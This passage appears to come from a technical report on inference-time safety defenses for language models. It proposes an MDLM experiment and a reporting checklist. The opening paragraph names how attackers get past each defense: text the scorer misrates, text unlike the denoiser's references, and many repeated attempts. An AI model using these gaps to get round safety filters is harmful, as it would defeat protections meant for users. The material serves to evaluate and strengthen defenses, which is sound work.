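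The defenses also have different weaknesses. Harmful text that the shared scorer wrongly rates as safe can get past both best-of-N and steering. The denoiser is more likely to miss harmful text that doesn't resemble its reference set. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

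To test how well the defenses resist attack, evaluators should tell skilled attackers how each one works and give them the same time and number of queries against each. They should report the share of harmful goals the attackers achieve and the time to the first success. Fixed prompts are still useful for measuring ordinary failures and for checking that an update hasn't made them more common.

### A redesigned MDLM experiment

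The MDLM comparison left open why best-of-8 did so badly and whether any method beat the unmodified model. A larger experiment could answer both questions:

1. Choose 1,500 toxic and 1,500 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, plus 200 of each for tuning. Take the denoiser's reference texts from BeaverTails.
2. Generate 64 ordinary texts for each toxic prompt and eight for each harmless one, using the original 1,000 steps and 1,024 tokens. Score them all with one toxicity classifier, and label them all with a separate judge that sees only the continuation.
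3. Use this bank to calculate curves for best-of-N, first-pass sampling and filter-then-rank. Compare two halves of the bank as a null test.
4. Run steering with 2, 4, 8 and 16 particles. On the tuning prompts, choose between the difference and max potentials, several values of λ, and 5 or 50 rounds of resampling.
5. Run the denoiser at several strengths, with and without the filter. Add a control that lowers the temperature for the same 125 steps but uses no reference texts.
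6. Time real runs of every method on the same GPU, and repeat the steering and denoiser runs with three seeds.
7. Have people label 200 texts from each method without knowing which method produced them.

At 9 seconds per text, the toxic half of the bank would take 240 GPU-hours. Steering with eight particles would take about 130 GPU-hours per seed at the original speed, and less with fewer rounds of scoring. With 1,500 paired prompts, the experiment could detect a difference of about 4 points if d is near 31%.

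| Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Many toxic prompts have no safe text among 64 | Independent draws can't help much on these prompts, so steering has its best chance there |
| Most prompts have safe texts, but best-of-N often selects unsafe ones | The scorer and judge disagree, so a better scorer would help more than a better search |
| Eight particles beat best-of-8 but not best-of-N at equal time | Steering improves the drafts, but not enough to pay for the scoring |
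| Eight particles beat best-of-N at equal time | The early scores identify drafts worth copying, and steering is the stronger baseline |
| The lower temperature works as well as the denoiser | The reference texts add little |
| The denoiser beats first-pass sampling at equal average time, with similar quality | The denoiser is a real improvement on toxic prompts, and the harmless prompts show whether it is worth using on all traffic |
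| The denoiser with a filter beats either one alone | The two prevent different failures and work well together |
| The null test finds a clear difference | The procedure probably has an error to fix before anyone interprets the other results |

### Reporting checklist

- The generator, sampling settings, length limit and number of steps
- The scorer, its threshold and what it reads, and the same details for the judge
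- The selection rule, stopping rule, tie-breaking rule and fallback
- For steering, the potential, λ, resampling schedule and method of scoring unfinished drafts
- The settings tried for each method and the separate prompts used for tuning
- Curves of unsafe rate, refusal rate and quality over several budgets
- Generator passes, scorer calls, average and slowest response times, throughput and peak memory
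- The hardware, number of GPUs, batch size and software versions
- One-off costs and the number of requests needed to recover them
- Separate results for harmful and harmless prompts, including broken outputs and failed searches
- The number of prompts and seeds, paired tests and 95% intervals
- The label for every output, so that others can repeat the analysis
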